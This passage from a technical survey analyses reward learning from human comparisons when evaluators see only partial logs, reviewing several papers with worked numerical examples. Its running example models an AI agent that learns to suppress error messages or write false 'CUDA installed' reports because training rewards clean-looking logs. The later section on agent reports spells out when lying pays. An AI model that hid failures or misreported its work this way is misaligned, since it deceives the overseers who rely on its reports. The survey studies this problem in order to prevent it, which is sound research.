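All three return functions produce the same choices, but only the true one makes the open attempt optimal. A learner who knows B perfectly but settles on either alternative will train the agent to suppress errors. At these settings, the success trade favours suppression when the shift exceeds 0.5, and the silence trade favours it when u exceeds 2.

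The last column is the observation return, G_obs, which a standard learner infers. With deterministic observations, all sequences that share a log have the same G_obs. If the evaluator considers only sequences that could have produced the log, averaging G_obs over them gives the same value, so B·G_obs = B·G. Knowing B alone therefore never rules out G_obs. The requirement that the return be a sum of rewards can rule it out, but G_obs meets that requirement in the driver example with equal suspicion.

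A model that gives one score to a whole response, as reward models for language models usually do, can represent any return function. The ambiguity is therefore all of ker B, and a learner that knows B may still reach exactly the same result as standard learning.

### How large the loss can be

A policy's regret is the true value it loses compared with the best policy. In the table, the regret of suppression is only 0.5. For any one true return, regret is finite because it cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst policies. But the learner doesn't know which of the compatible returns is true, and the ambiguity doesn't limit how far apart those returns can be.

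Suppose a hidden success is worth 11 + t and an open success 11 − t, with everything else as before. Every value of t gives the same choices. If t is −100, an agent that always suppresses errors loses 100.5 per episode compared with trying openly. If t is 100, an agent that always tries openly loses 99.5 compared with suppressing errors. An agent that picks one of the two at random has a value of 3.25 whatever t is, but in both cases it loses about 50 compared with the best policy. Whatever the learner decides, some values of t that fit the data make its loss arbitrarily large. Lang and colleagues therefore say that ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret.

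Known limits on the return make the possible loss finite. If the developer knows that no successful installation is worth more than 20, on the scale where a visible failure is −4, then t lies between −9 and 9. Along this direction, an agent that always suppresses errors loses at most 9.5, and one that picks at random loses at most 4.75. The developer has to get the limit from a source other than the comparisons.

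A developer could also assume that a success is worth the same however the agent logged it, and treat C and Cₕ as one state. This removes the success trade completely. The assumption is plausible here, but it is about what the evaluator wants, and the choices provide no evidence for or against it.

### The NumPy example

In the NumPy example, six state sequences produce five logs. Only stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly produce the same log. So ker B is one-dimensional, and its elements lower the return of stopping by p_default × u and raise the return of the quiet installation by (1 − p_default) × u.

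This can come from rewards only if installing Python adds the same amount to the return whether the agent then stops or fails to install NumPy. Both kinds of episode also occur without Python, so both amounts are defined. Each of the two logs with an error message comes from only one sequence, so the amount must be its true value, 1. The log of an agent that stops at once is also unambiguous, so the return of stopping after Python is fixed, and so is the return of the quiet success. The ambiguity is therefore zero. Γ and B·Γ both have rank 5, which confirms this.

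The learner can do the calculation explicitly. Suppose p_default = 0.9, r = 1, and an empty log has value 0.

- An error after Python beats an error without it by 1, so stopping after Python must also be worth 1 more than stopping at once.
- The evaluator values the "Python only" log at 5.5, which must equal 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (return of the quiet success).
- The quiet success is therefore worth (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6, which is the true return.

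With p_default = 0.1, the log is worth 1.5 and the same steps again give 6, but the last step divides by 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in the value of the log becomes an error of 1 in the return. At p_default = 0, the evaluator never considers a quiet success, so the learner cannot find out what one is worth.

The true return can be recovered in this example even though neither sufficient condition holds, since B and B·Γ both have nonzero kernels. Recovery depends only on the overlap between the kernel of B and the image of Γ.

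The theorem assumes that the learner has comparisons of every possible log, including those that come from clumsy behaviour. This assumption can easily fail in practice. The first step of the calculation uses a log in which the agent tried to install NumPy without Python, which a competent agent would never do. If the comparisons never include such a log, the ambiguity is one-dimensional again.

The calculation also assumes that a failed NumPy installation has the same reward with and without Python, because the model has only one state for it. If a modeller splits that state in two, so that the evaluator may mind one kind of failure more than the other, the ambiguity returns. Each of the six sequences then has a reward that can be adjusted separately, so rewards can produce any return function. Proposition C.27 in Lang and colleagues shows that this happens whenever the sequences can be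 ordered so that each contains a state that appears in none of the earlier ones. A more detailed description of the states can therefore make the return harder to recover, because it allows the evaluator's goals to differ in more ways.

### Observations that merge sequences

Proposition C.11 generalises the counting argument. If observations are deterministic and two or more sequences produce the same log, there are fewer logs than sequences, so B maps a longer list of numbers to a shorter one. Some different lists must then give the same result, so ker B is nonzero. For a Bayesian evaluator, each log shared by k sequences adds k − 1 dimensions to the kernel (Proposition C.25). Full observation is essentially the only deterministic case in which B loses no information. In every other case, recovery depends on the structure of the rewards.

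That structure doesn't help when an episode has only one choice and one outcome, because the reward and the return are then the same. Example C.31 has three outcomes, a, b and c, and the evaluator cannot tell a from c. Whatever the true rewards are, some compatible reward function ranks a highest. Suppose a is worth −10, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1, and the evaluator thinks an ambiguous observation has a 20% chance of being a. They value it at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2. Rewards of 2 for a and −2 for c give the same value, so a learner could conclude that a is the best outcome when it is the worst.

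A learner that knows B can do worse than a standard one. In Example C.29, a and b look the same and have the same reward, and c is better than both. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the evaluator considers a and b equally likely. A standard learner gives a and b the value 0 and c the value 1, so it correctly trains the agent to choose c. A learner that knows B may choose any compatible reward function, including 2 for a, −2 for b and 1 for c, and train the agent to choose a. Standard learning succeeds here because it gives equal values to things that look the same, and a and b do have equal rewards. Lang and colleagues conclude that a learner needs some way to choose among compatible returns, or to act cautiously when it cannot.

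When episodes have several steps, timing can help an evaluator distinguish hidden states that look the same. Example C.32 has one visible state and two such hidden states, and the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how long each hidden state tends to last. The hidden states could represent a server that is quiet because of a routine restart, which is usually short, or a crash, which is usually long. If the server is quiet for one step, the evaluator thinks a restart is 90% likely. If it is quiet for two steps, a restart and a crash are equally likely.

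Let the true reward per step be 0 when the server is running, −1 during a restart and −10 during a crash, with no discounting. The evaluator values one quiet step at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, and two quiet steps at 2 × (0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10)) = −11. With the restart and crash rewards as unknowns, these two equations have only one solution, −1 and −10. Here ker(B·Γ) is zero although ker B is not. If both hidden states typically lasted equally long, the two equations would contain the same information and the learner could not separate the two rewards.

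The same thing can happen by accident. In the earlier example about hiding bad luck, an agent starts in a, b or c, and the evaluator can't tell a from b. Let c be worth 0. A record with two ambiguous states is worth R(a) + R(b). If the evaluator thinks a single ambiguous state is equally likely to be a or b, a record with one ambiguous state is worth half of that, so both records give the learner the same equation. If the total is −9, R(a) and R(b) could be −10 and 1, the true values, or 3 and −12. If the evaluator instead gives b a 60% chance, a single ambiguous state is worth −3.4, and the true values are the only solution. With discounting, recovery fails only if the probability of b is exactly γ times the probability of a.

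Exact coincidences like this one, or like equal suspicion in the driver example, are unlikely in a real evaluator. Near-coincidences are more likely, and they leave the ambiguity at zero in theory but make the answer very sensitive to small errors. The ambiguity in the success trade does not depend on such a coincidence. C and Cₕ appear in only one log, at the same step and always with the same odds, so no adjustment to p_hide or p_W can separate them as long as the evaluator believes only explanations that fit the log.

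### Observations that are only noisy

Noise loses less information than merging does. Let **O** be the matrix of probabilities P(o | s), with one row per state sequence and one column per observation sequence. Proposition C.13 assumes that there are as many possible observation sequences as state sequences, and that the evaluator is Bayesian with a prior that gives every state sequence positive probability. Under these assumptions, ker B = {0} if and only if ker **O** = {0}.

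The proof uses Bayes' rule, B(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s)/P(o). The matrix B is therefore the transpose of O with each row and column multiplied by a positive number. These operations don't change whether a matrix is invertible, so B is invertible exactly when O is.

Example C.30 is the case mentioned earlier in which the evaluator sees one of two labels, which is correct two times in three. If the evaluator considers outcomes a and b equally likely beforehand, they believe after seeing label a that outcome a has a 2/3 chance. With true rewards of −1 for a and 2 for b, they value label a at 0 and label b at 1. The learner sees this gap of 1 and, knowing that the noise shrinks every gap to a third of its size, recovers the true gap of 3.

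It might seem enough that every outcome has its own pattern of observations. Lang and colleagues show in Remark C.15 that it isn't. They give three outcomes with these chances of producing each of three observations:

| Outcome | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The evaluator could eventually identify an outcome by observing it many times, but observes each outcome only once. The third row is the average of the other two, so if the evaluator considers all three outcomes equally likely beforehand, adding 1 to the rewards of outcomes 1 and 2 and subtracting 2 from the reward of outcome 3 leaves the value of every observation unchanged.

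### When the learner does not know what the evaluator saw

So far the learner has known which logs the evaluator compared, which is reasonable if software produces the logs and can pass the learner a copy. If the evaluator watches a robot in a room, the learner may know only what happened and how likely each observation was. For each pair of state sequences, the learner then sees the evaluator's choice probabilities averaged over all the pairs of observations that could have resulted.

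Theorem C.9 gives a condition for undoing this average. If ker **O** = {0}, the learner can calculate the choice probabilities for observations from those for sequences. If the ambiguity is also zero, the learner can recover the return up to a constant. For deterministic observations, ker **O** is always {0}, because each log comes from at least one sequence and the learner can look up the log's value at that sequence. The driver and NumPy examples therefore need only the rank calculation.

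In the example with two labels, suppose β is 1, so the evaluator prefers label a to label b 26.9% of the time. When the outcomes are a and b, both labels are correct with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. The labels are the same with probability 4/9, and the evaluator is then equally likely to choose either outcome. Overall, the evaluator prefers outcome a 42.3% of the time. A learner that inverted the sigmoid directly would infer a gap of 0.31. A learner that knows the noise can work out that the observed probability is (1 + x)/3, where x is the probability that the evaluator prefers label a to label b. It can then recover x = 26.9%, the gap of 1 between the labels, and the gap of 3 between the outcomes.

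The condition on **O** is sufficient but not necessary. Lang and colleagues show this with an environment that has only one possible sequence, which produces either of two observations at random. The matrix **O** then has a nonzero kernel, but either episode in a comparison is equally likely to be chosen, and there are no differences in return to recover.

The same method repairs the damage from the fault that dropped the "CUDA installed" line from the log half the time. With this fault, success beat stopping in 71.5% of comparisons. A learner who knows about the fault knows that half of those comparisons were between two identical logs, which the evaluator decided by a coin flip. Success must therefore have won 93.1% of the other half, which with β = 0.2 gives a gap of 13, the correct gap between a log worth 11 and one worth −2. The learner has recovered the values of all five logs despite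 the fault, but the success trade and the silence trade are still open, because they come from B.

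## Choosing a model when other information is missing

The belief matrix describes an evaluator who misses part of what the agent did, but information can be missing in other ways. An evaluator's mood may affect their feedback without the learner knowing. Evaluators may have different needs that they never mention, or be shown the whole outcome but read only the first few lines. The learner may misunderstand how the environment works, or use a reward model that cannot represent something the evaluator cares about. These problems need different models, and fixing one can make another worse.

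### An evaluator whose mood changes

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reactions depend on an internal state that nobody else observes. In its example, someone reading a chatbot's answer may be amused by one passage and frustrated by the next.

The agent and the learner see every state s and action a. At each step h the evaluator also has an internal state u_h, which can depend on everything that has happened so far, including their earlier internal states. The reward is r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), and the feedback is a noisy signal of it, such as a thumbs-up that becomes more likely as the reward rises. Feedback arrives at p of the H steps in an episode, so it can come in the middle as well as at the end. In the comparison version, the evaluator follows two episodes, and the feedback at each of the p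 steps depends on the difference between the two rewards.

A policy's value depends only on the average reward given the visible history, so the learner does not need to know the internal states. Kausik and colleagues also assume that the visible history determines the internal state, through a rule the learner does not know. The learner then has to estimate one unknown function, from histories to rewards, which it can do from feedback.

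Their main results are bounds on regret, here added up over T episodes of learning. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm POR-UCRL is at most of the order of

(pS√(HA) + Σₕ √(d_E,h × d_C,h)) × √T

S is the number of visible states, A is the number of actions, and the sum runs over the p steps with feedback. Both d_E and d_C measure how complicated the reward function could be. Roughly, d_E is the number of times a new observation can differ from the prediction of a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones, and d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions the learner has to tell apart. Because the bound grows with √T, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. If the learner treated every history as a separate state, the first term would grow exponentially with the length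 of the episode.

An agent that ignores the history can permanently earn less than one that uses it. In one example with two states, a coin flip decides the next state whatever the agent does. The evaluator is satisfied only if the agent takes action 2 until the second state appears and action 1 from then on. An agent that remembers the history can always earn the full reward of 1, but an agent that knows only the current state and the step number earns at most 3/4. If it is in the first state at step 3, it cannot tell whether the second state appeared at step 2, so it chooses the wrong action in half of these cases, which is a quarter of all episodes.

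Feedback during the episode can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit, provided all the earlier digits were correct. If the lock has six digits with ten options each, someone who hears every click needs at most 60 attempts, while someone who learns only whether the whole combination was right may need a million. Kausik and colleagues also prove that with feedback only at the end, the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as √(AᴴT). With feedback at every digit, the existing algorithm GOLF avoids the exponential term, but POR-UCRL does not, because it learns the reward for each step separately.

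If a developer gave the result of each comparison to an algorithm designed for ratings, as if it were a rating of the pair, the algorithm would learn to show users one good answer and one terrible one. This is because the pair with the strongest result is the best policy next to the worst. Kausik and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies that could still be the best and comparing the pair whose result is most uncertain. This gives the same regret bound as the one above.

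The paper reports no experiments. Its model fits a long tutoring conversation, where a student's patience depends on what the chatbot has already said and the aim is to keep the student satisfied. It doesn't fit the driver example, because the model's reward is the evaluator's satisfaction. If a clean log pleases the evaluator, the episode counts as good even when the log hides a failure, so overestimation error is zero by definition.

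### Evaluators who know more than the learner

In the driver example, the evaluator lacks information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the reverse case, in which the evaluator's choices depend on a hidden context z that the learner never receives. It could be the evaluator's income, the instructions they were following or the day of the week. Alternative a has utility u(a, z), and an evaluator in context z picks the alternative with the higher utility. The learner sees only p(a, b), which is how often evaluators choose a over b across all contexts.

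Their main theorem is that, when every pair is compared equally often, standard learning from these frequencies produces scores that rank the alternatives by Borda count. This voting rule gives each alternative the average share of comparisons it wins. The rankings match because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each alternative must equal the number it actually had, so an alternative with more wins needs a higher score.

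Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that the information has a value of −1 for them, because they have to read past it, and 10 for everyone else. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so training removes the information.

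It is not enough for the majority to be right about every pair, as another of their examples shows:

| Alternative | Utility for 60% of evaluators | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Alternative a beats b and c 60% of the time each, while b beats c 90% of the time. In each pair, the alternative that wins the majority of comparisons also has the higher average, but b has the highest Borda count (counting each alternative as tying with itself) because it beats c so often. At the best fit, the learned model would predict that b beats a 54% of the time.

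No other way of analysing the comparisons could fix this in general. If c were worth 100 instead of 2 to the last 10% of evaluators, all the choices would stay the same, but c would have the highest average utility, 11.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method of learning from comparisons, there is some case where the learned ranking differs from the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that standard learning gets the ranking right if the context's effects on the alternatives are independent and have the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Numerical ratings would reveal the average utility in every case, but only if evaluators could report their utilities accurately and on the same scale.

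Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to lie. In the table, suppose the evaluators who like a best (60%) claim to prefer c to b. Then b's Borda count falls to 0.4 and c's rises to 0.53, so a wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each alternative instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some evaluators had judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. In the original data, one could usually tell from the prompt which criterion the evaluator had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

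| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution as mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distribution over ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

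The cautious versions score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. When the two distributional models scored answers by the mean instead, they did worse than the standard model, preferring the harmful answer in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs. The improvement therefore comes from the cautious scoring, which the distributions make possible. The distributions also revealed the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the mean-and-variance model, the visible text explained 53% of the variation in utility for the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and their relabelling made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data.

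Caution helps in this case because the minority objection is about harm. It would not help the low-income students, because an answer that mentions the Pell Grant has a wide distribution, and the bottom 1% comes from users who find the mention a nuisance. The model applies to any company that pools feedback from different users or from evaluators with different instructions. But a wide distribution is only evidence that people disagree, and someone still has to decide whose view should count.

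### An evaluator with limited attention

The three percentages in the example above (60, 60 and 90) could also come from a single evaluator who pays more attention to some comparisons than to others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be close to 50–50 either because the alternatives are almost equally good or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Standard learning treats both cases as small differences.

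In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that the evaluator picks one alternative over another is

ℓ = η + β_z × Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the evaluator would find after careful thought. The multiplier β_z measures how strongly this difference affects the choice. It plays the same role as β in the usual choice rule, but it can differ from one comparison to the next. The default η covers everything else that favors one alternative, such as the order of the alternatives or a preference for a familiar format. The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of the average choice and does not claim that the theory implies it in general.

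Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults. The evaluator's attention multipliers are 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. As in the earlier example, the majority prefers the option with the higher reward in every pair, but standard learning ranks B first.

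Xing gives a test for data of this kind. If each alternative has one fixed score, the log odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to those for A over C. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but the log odds for A over C are 0.4, so no set of fixed scores can produce these choices.

A failed test rules out a single Boltzmann-rational evaluator who sees a fixed log for each episode. It does not distinguish uneven attention from a mixture of evaluators, and the right response depends on which is present. Without defaults, uneven attention never reverses a majority, so a developer could rank the alternatives by majority and get the right order. With a mixture of evaluators, however, c could be the best alternative.

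Misleading feedback can also pass the test. The driver example passes it perfectly, because the choices between logs follow the observation return and so the log odds add up. Limited attention cannot explain the most damaging choices in that example, because it can shrink a difference to zero but cannot reverse it. The evaluator with p_hide = 1/6 prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 69% of the time, although the hidden failure is worse by 1. To represent this choice with a multiplier of 0.2, Xing's formula needs a default of 1 in favour of the silent log, and the formula provides no basis for that default.

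If defaults are allowed, the data place no constraint on the rewards. For any rewards and multipliers, setting η = ℓ − β_zΔ for each pair matches every choice probability exactly. Without defaults, an uneven split in choices between two alternatives shows which is better but not by how much.

Weak attention also increases the number of comparisons a learner needs. When the learner knows the multiplier, the information about Δ in one choice is proportional to β_z². If two alternatives differ by 5 and β_z is 0.2, Xing's bound implies that a learner needs at least 4 comparisons to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. If β_z is 0.02, it needs at least 325. If β_z is 0 and there is no default, every choice is a fair coin flip and no number of comparisons is enough.

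Xing looked for the predicted inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs of 32 models. No set of scores could account for 4.2% of the total variation in the log odds, measured as a sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and a share this large less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, and it weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each model. As Xing acknowledges, it may also have nothing to do with attention, since the votes mix many people and prompts.

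The other experiment used existing data on 25 people who made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the difference varied sixfold. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, and fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. Xing therefore suggests that companies record response times.

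The experiment with bars does not test hidden failures, the case that matters most, because every difference was visible. An evaluator who reads a clean log and has no reason to suspect a problem may answer quickly, so the response time would not reveal the failure. The model fits better when the evidence is available but tedious to check, as when someone has two minutes to compare two long pieces of code.

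### A reward that leaves something out

Careful evaluators are no help if the reward model has no term for what they noticed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them, where all the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete reward makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between installing software (x hours) and checking its security (y hours), and the result is worth ln x + ln y. An even split is worth 3.2. If the reward includes only installation, the agent moves towards x = 10, and the value falls to about 0 at y = 0.1 and to −4.6 at y = 0.001, with no lower limit. Better outcomes are possible if the reward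 can depend on the full state of the world or if the person can revise it as the agent works. The model fits tasks where the designer can list only some of the goals. Comparisons cannot recover an omitted attribute until someone adds it to the reward model.

### A learner with a slightly wrong model of the environment

In the NumPy example, a "Python only" log is worth 1.5 at p_default = 0.1. A learner who knows the belief matrix exactly can recover the true value of a quiet success, 6, from that value. If the learner wrongly believes that p_default is 0.2, it infers (1.5 − 0.8)/0.2 = 3.5. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, it would then prefer verbose logs, worth 2.5, to the quiet attempt, which it would value at 1.75. More comparisons would not correct the error, because they would only make the learner more certain of the 1.5, which is already right.

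Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how such errors spread. The learner sees actions and observations but not the environment's hidden states. It uses its estimates of how states change and what observations they produce to update its belief about the hidden state at each step, by Bayes' rule. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The evaluator's comparisons follow the sigmoid rule, applied to the expected features under the correct beliefs. The evaluator therefore reasons correctly about what they see, and only the learner's model of the environment is wrong.

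A wrong model adds a new error to the belief at every step, and these errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci find a condition under which they don't. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action, and let κ_Φ be the smallest overlap between the observations from any two states. An overlap of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The condition is

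α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Their stability theorem then says that after t steps the average error in the belief is at most

(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) × M × (δ_w + (3 − 2κ_Φ)/2 × δ_θ)

where δ_w and δ_θ are the errors in the estimated parameters for observations and for state changes, and M is a bound on the size of the features in the environment model. The error in the belief is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event.

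With κ_P = 0.8, κ_Φ = 0.5, M = 1 and both parameter errors at 0.02, α is 0.5 and the belief error is at most 0.08 on average, however long the episode lasts. With κ_P = 0.7 the limit doubles to 0.16, and with κ_P = 0.6 the theorem no longer applies.

The condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. If observations are very informative, so that κ_Φ is close to 0, κ_P has to be above 3/4. The driver example is far from meeting this condition. If the agent tries to install CUDA after installing the drivers, CUDA either installs or fails, while the same action after stopping changes nothing. The two cases have no outcome in common, so κ_P is 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it excludes tasks in which a hidden mistake has lasting effects.

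The resulting error in the learned reward has three parts. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second comes from the wrong beliefs and shrinks only if the model of the environment improves. The third comes from a penalty that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features. Zolnouri and Cayci also show how the learner can estimate the environment from recorded actions and observations, but the guarantee requires a starting guess close to the truth. Their experiments use synthetic data.

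The model fits a dialogue system that infers a user's goals from what they type, if developers have grouped goals and messages into a manageable number of categories. It does not fit an evaluator who misreads the log, because their beliefs differ from a perfect reasoner's.

### A user with a hidden bias

People also give feedback by choosing what to use. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, such as software tools, each with an unknown chance of success. The user updates their beliefs correctly but may misperceive the outcomes. They choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a success rate for each option from their current beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw. An AI system sees only the choices and tries to work out whether they reflect what the user wants or a bias. This setting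 has no pairwise comparisons between episodes, but it raises the same problem of identifying preferences from behaviour.

In the simplest form of bias, the user registers a success as a success with fixed probability u, and a failure as a success with fixed probability v. Suppose u = 1, v = 0.5, and two tools work 80% and 50% of the time. The user then experiences success rates of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Biechy and colleagues prove that an unbiased user whose tools really work 90% and 75% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs, would always choose in exactly the same way. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot tell the two users apart. The bias does limited harm in this example because both users prefer the better tool, which holds whenever u is greater than v.

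Confirmation bias is worse, because the user becomes more likely to overlook an option's failures as they grow more confident in it. With certain initial beliefs, they then have a positive probability of choosing a worse option forever. An AI system that mistook this repeated choice for a preference would recommend the option even more. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal this bias.

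A system can test for confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row and observing what they choose next. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user was confident enough beforehand, a finite number of failures can distinguish the two with any desired accuracy, and they give a formula for that number. In the main version of the test, the user has to stay with the option during the failures. A user with a fixed bias and v = 0 registers every failure, so the test cannot distinguish them from an unbiased user.

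The model fits a recommendation system whose users keep returning to the same product. The system learns from the test only which kind of user it has, not how much each option is worth to them. Another drawback is that the user has to put up with failures that the system caused on purpose.

### Finding out which information is missing

Comparisons alone rarely show which model applies, but a developer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If votes that fail a consistency test pass it once the developer sorts them by evaluator or instruction, hidden context is the likely cause. If the same people choose differently when they have more time, attention was limiting them. If their choices change only when someone shows them the final state of the computer, the problem is what they could see, and the developer needs a belief matrix. Several of these causes can be present at once,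 and none of the models covers them all.

| Model | Who lacks what | What learning finds | Is the true return identifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lang and colleagues | The evaluator lacks part of the outcome | With standard learning and deterministic observations, the observation return | Only if the learner knows the belief matrix and the ambiguity is zero |
| Kausik and colleagues | The learner lacks the evaluator's internal state | A policy close to the best one | In effect yes, if the visible history determines the internal state and the return means the evaluator's satisfaction |
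| Siththaranjan and colleagues | The learner lacks the context of each choice | A ranking by Borda count | Not in general; the ranking is right if the context affects all alternatives in the same random way |
| Xing | The evaluator lacks the attention to notice some differences | A compromise between inconsistent choices | No; without defaults, only which of two compared alternatives is better |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The reward lacks some attributes that matter | A policy that neglects those attributes | Not until someone adds them |
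| Zolnouri and Cayci | The learner lacks the hidden state and an exact model of the environment | Approximate weights for the features of the reward | Approximately, with an error that more comparisons do not remove |
| Biechy and colleagues | The observer lacks the outcomes as the user perceived them | With deliberate failures, whether the user has confirmation bias | Not from choices alone if the bias is fixed; the test for confirmation bias does not measure the return |

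## When the agent can change what the evaluator sees

An agent that suppresses an error message chooses between two logs that the software writes, while an agent that writes its own progress report can produce any record. In the basic model of Lang and colleagues, observations depend only on the state, so the modeller has to represent each such choice as a separate state. This also works for reports, but only to a limited extent.

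### Putting the report into the state

Suppose that in the driver example the evaluator reads only a one-line report from the agent instead of the log. After installing the drivers and trying CUDA, the agent writes either "CUDA installed" or "CUDA failed". A modeller can split the failed state into one with an honest report and one with a false report, so that the observation again depends only on the state. Standard learning still maximises the apparent value, because the proof requires only that each episode produces exactly one record.

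However, lying in a report pays off more easily than hiding an error. Let t be the probability the evaluator assigns to a report of success being true, and let a false report carry the same penalty r as a hidden failure. The evaluator values a report of success at 11t − (1 − t)(4 + r) and an honest report of failure at −4. The false report looks better whenever

t > r / (15 + r)

With r = 1, the evaluator only has to think the report has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being true. Suppressing errors was worthwhile only if the evaluator gave the innocent explanation of a silent log more than a 1 in 6 chance.

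False reports also remove the reward for doing the work. With t = 0.9 and r = 1, a report of success is worth 9.4, so an agent that always reports success has that apparent value whether CUDA installs every time or never. An agent that reports honestly and succeeds half the time has an apparent value of 2.7.

Splitting the state also adds ambiguity. If the return of a true report of success falls by (1 − t)u and that of a false one rises by tu, the evaluator's choices stay the same, so even a learner who knows t cannot tell how much the evaluator minds being lied to. If reports are free text, the model also needs a state for every possible report and a row in the belief matrix for every text. The belief matrix is fixed, but how far a report of success can be trusted depends on how often the agent lies. Modelling a human and an agent who respond to each other requires a two-player game.

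### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) studied a version in which both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where each player may see only part of it.

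At each step both players act, and the next state depends on both actions. Each player then receives their own observation, which can depend on the new state and on either action. The reward depends on the state, the actions and a parameter θ that describes the human's goals. A policy maps a player's observations and actions so far to their next action. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected total reward. Finding one is provably intractable in general, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal policies in a simpler repeated game, where the human acts on a private goal and the assistant responds to that action.

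Learning from comparisons fits this framework if the human's only action is to pick the better of two episodes. The important difference is that the assistant in an assistance game maximises the true reward and treats the human's choices only as evidence about it.

Emmons and colleagues give an example of how this changes the incentive to hide errors. An assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, but it can turn logging on first. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its failures.

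### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, perhaps by adding random noise. For example, a full log is more informative than the same log with lines deleted, because someone could produce the shortened log from the full one but not the reverse.

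This definition works only if observations can depend directly on actions. In the driver example, a visible failure and a hidden failure are different states with different rewards, so suppressing errors does not technically count as interference. The modeller has to remove the log from the state and drop the penalty r before the definition applies.

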